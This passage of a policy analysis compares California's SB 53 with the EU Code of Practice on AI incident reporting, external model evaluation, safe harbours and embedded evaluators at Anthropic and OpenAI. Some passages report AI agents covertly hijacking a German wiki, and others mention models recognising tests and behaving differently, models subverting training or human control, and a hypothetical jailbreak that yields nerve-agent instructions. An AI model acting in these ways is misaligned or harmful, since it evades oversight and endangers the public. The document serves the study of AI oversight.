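OpenAI also filed a report about agents that took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Outside researchers found the agents, which illustrates the California report's point that companies can report only what they notice.

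OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not fully clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Little public evidence shows how many reports either authority has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's reporting portal page, gives no figure. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

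It is also hard to judge whether the authorities could handle many reports. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 people. The enforcement team the EU presented in July 2026 had 38, though the figures may not cover the same staff. The AI Office can demand further information, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no specific power to do so.

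### Is a narrow start better?

The case for starting with narrow reporting requirements is strongest against the broadest European category, breaches of fundamental rights, which could include discrimination against a single job applicant. So many people use these models that if companies reported every such case, the AI Office might struggle to find the serious ones. The Code lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, which reduces the paperwork but not the number of cases to assess. But critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) fault SB 53 because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, disinformation and environmental damage.

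SB 53's reporting rules are also narrower than the worry about noise justifies. Theft of frontier model weights is serious and easy to define, and reports of it would hardly overwhelm an agency. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They add that if companies report only deaths and massive damage, governments will learn little they would not have known anyway.

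The California report contributed partly to this gap. It describes adverse event reporting as a way to monitor models after release, while the breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal test. But its examples of harm include financial losses, and it presents the first definition as one that would change. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition of a critical safety incident and has no mechanism for widening it. The law requires an annual review of which models and developers it covers, but not of that definition, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot widen the definition itself.

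The known incidents of 2026 suggest that California's immediate problem is too few reports. Singer, Cuéllar and Ian Klaus, who co-wrote the California report, also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). *Trust but Verify*, released in November, says that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53. A broader definition of a reportable incident would still need a vote in the legislature.

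## Who outside the company would test the models?

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and a developer can disclose only the risks it has noticed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders should test the models as well, because developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that is so new, complex and quick to spread.

Developers' own staff and the contractors they hire do most current testing. The California report defines third parties as people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, which makes it easier for them to report bad news. They also far outnumber the staff and contractors, since thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models. They are more varied too, because developers' staff come mainly from certain groups and places, often not the ones that suffer most when a model goes wrong. Outsiders can therefore notice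 harms that the staff overlook.

Bommasani and colleagues think developers would benefit too. If outsiders have verified a company's safety claims, the company can show that it follows good practice, which may reduce its legal liability. Publishing the results would also make it easier to see which companies cut corners.

### Two remedies and no mandate

Anyone can use most of the major models, but the terms of service often prohibit safety research. This is the main obstacle for outside researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit if they expose a flaw. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith researchers from such retaliation. The California report supports a safe harbour and compares it to the protections that cybersecurity testers already have.

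Its other remedy is a channel that carries findings to everyone who needs them. Suppose a researcher finds that an image model readily produces sexual images of children. The developer needs to know, and so do the suppliers of its training data, who should check their datasets for real images of abuse, and the businesses whose apps run on the model. Other developers may need to know too, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the same channel could also carry reports of adverse events.

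California's frontier AI report does not propose a law requiring developers to have outsiders audit their models. It mentions that New York and Illinois were considering bills with annual audits, but doesn't recommend that California do the same. It leaves room for a mandate, though, by listing third-party assessment among the policies that would need a threshold.

### Testing before release under the Code

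The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but CSIS notes that they can use their own staff. The Code of Practice adds outside evaluators. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while companies objected during the drafting that outside evaluation went beyond the Act.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test a model in addition to the company's own tests (safety and security chapter, Appendix 3.5). The evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

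The company must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, this can include:

- the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering
- the version with the fewest safeguards, since a safeguarded model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer
- relevant training data and the results of earlier tests
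- computing power and engineering support

Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exemption mostly applies to smaller and cheaper models, because a new flagship usually outperforms its predecessor. The reference model need not have had an outside test. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published, provided that the company has no reason to think its risks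 are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the evaluation then took another 20 business days, the whole process would last about eight weeks, which is long for an industry that releases models every few months. The Code does not cover cases where evaluators exist but reject the company's terms. The company must explain the missing evaluation in its Model Report, so the AI Office would at least see the reason, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

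### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers models already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too, but there is no exception for signatories that search for evaluators and fail to find them.

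The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or by technical means such as closing an account, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

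### Whom do the safe harbours protect?

The California report's safe harbour would protect a broad group of people, since the report's argument for it depends on the thousands who are willing to test models. The Code's ban on retaliation covers "the independent external evaluators", which seems to mean only those the company has selected. The two paragraphs before the ban describe how a company chooses among applicants and gives evaluators access, and one of the ban's conditions forbids evaluators to misuse "their access".

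A company that wanted to ban an uninvited researcher would have the stronger argument. The Code could still be read more broadly, because its glossary defines "independent external" without mentioning selection, and signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose.

Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account breaks the terms of service by getting a model to give detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The California report's safe harbour would protect her if she acted in good faith. Under the Code, the company could probably close her account. If the company had accepted her application under Measure 3.5, it could not punish her for the same test, and she could normally publish within six weeks of telling the company.

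California has not enacted the broader protection. SB 53 contains no safe harbour for outside researchers and does not create the channel the report proposed for sharing findings. Under the Code's procedures, vulnerability reports go only to the company concerned, so an evaluator who finds a flaw that affects five companies' models must contact each company separately.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays?

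The Code requires that an evaluator have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reach its conclusions free from the company's control. It does not prohibit fees. The effect of a fee probably depends on how much the evaluator relies on the money. A fee from one AI company would make little difference to a global consultancy, but it could be most of a small nonprofit's income. The nonprofit might then hesitate to publish anything that would lose it the next contract.

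The California report sets a stricter standard, under which a paid evaluator is a contractor, not a third party, even if the work is honest. It would allow such contracts but calls for public disclosure of whether the developer paid, how much time and access the evaluators had, and whether the contract limits what they can reveal.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying a consultancy, Accenture, to evaluate it from the inside. Accenture could well be independent under the Code, but it is a contractor by the California report's definition. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own evaluation, but neither text provides for it.

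### Audit duties in American law

Legislators briefly added an audit requirement to SB 53 that would have gone further than the California report. They later removed it, and on outside evaluation SB 53 now requires only that large developers disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, had much the same history. According to CSIS, the first version required third-party evaluation, but that requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the law the governor signed. Illinois's S.B. 315, which the state approved in 2026, does require third-party evaluation and also puts obligations on the evaluators. A Michigan bill would do the same but is far from passing. CSIS infers that some state legislators may be more willing than European policymakers to consider strict rules, though the evaluation requirement rarely survives industry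 opposition.

Companies do not dispute that outside testing is useful. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The disagreement is over whether testing should be mandatory. Under a voluntary system, a developer can choose its evaluators, set their terms and stop inviting them, and the developers that most need scrutiny have the least reason to volunteer.

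Opponents of a mandate can point out that AI auditing is not yet much of a profession. Qualified evaluators may be hard to find, and the Code makes an exception for companies whose search fails. Stanciuc reported in September 2026 that no standards existed for evaluators working inside AI companies, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. Without established rules like those used to audit company accounts, an AI auditor might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. Giving more people deep access to a model also creates more opportunities to steal it.

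The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for introducing a mandate gradually than for having none. Steady demand would give evaluators a reason to hire and train staff, and the Code's exception shows how a rule can apply before there are enough evaluators. The lack of standards is a harder objection to answer, because a legal duty can create demand for audits without ensuring that they are good.

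Another objection is that testing under both the Code and most audit proposals may come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and internal controls as much as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

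This criticism applies to Appendix 3.5. The Code requires companies to run lighter tests throughout development but does not require outsiders to take part. Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before release and repeat when it has to update its Model Report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, the largest developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. No law required this, although Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to the White House that they would work with outside evaluators.

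Anthropic went first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

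Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions. Anthropic described these as narrow, but three weeks later they turned out to be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust but cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

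OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept that promise.

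The clearest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's:

| Question | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| What will it examine? | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, over six weeks from early December |
| Which models can it use? | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
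| Who controls access? | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Who pays? | OpenAI covers computing and equipment but pays no fee |
| What can OpenAI keep from the public? | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Who sees the full report? | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. It is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own training or human control, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

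These terms improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards, much as the Code recommends. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

The new agreements only partly fit the Code. The Code allows companies to protect trade secrets and screen people for security, but it also calls for outside testing of each systemic risk. Transluce will mainly review OpenAI's own alignment tests, so its work could not replace outside tests for risks such as biological weapons. It is less clear whether the redactions fit the Code. If OpenAI counted Transluce as an evaluator under Measure 3.5, it could not easily justify permanently removing a finding about a released model, because companies can normally block publication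 for no more than 30 business days. But the measure gives evaluators no right to see internal tests or unreleased models, so it does not protect their right to publish what they learn from them. Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise in this area.

The evaluators do well on candour by the California report's standards. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which begins to fill one of the gaps in the field. But the evaluators all have contracts with the companies they examine, and a few small teams cannot supply the scale and diversity that Bommasani and colleagues wanted from outsiders. The agreements also do not protect the doctoral student with an ordinary account. Transluce itself says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.
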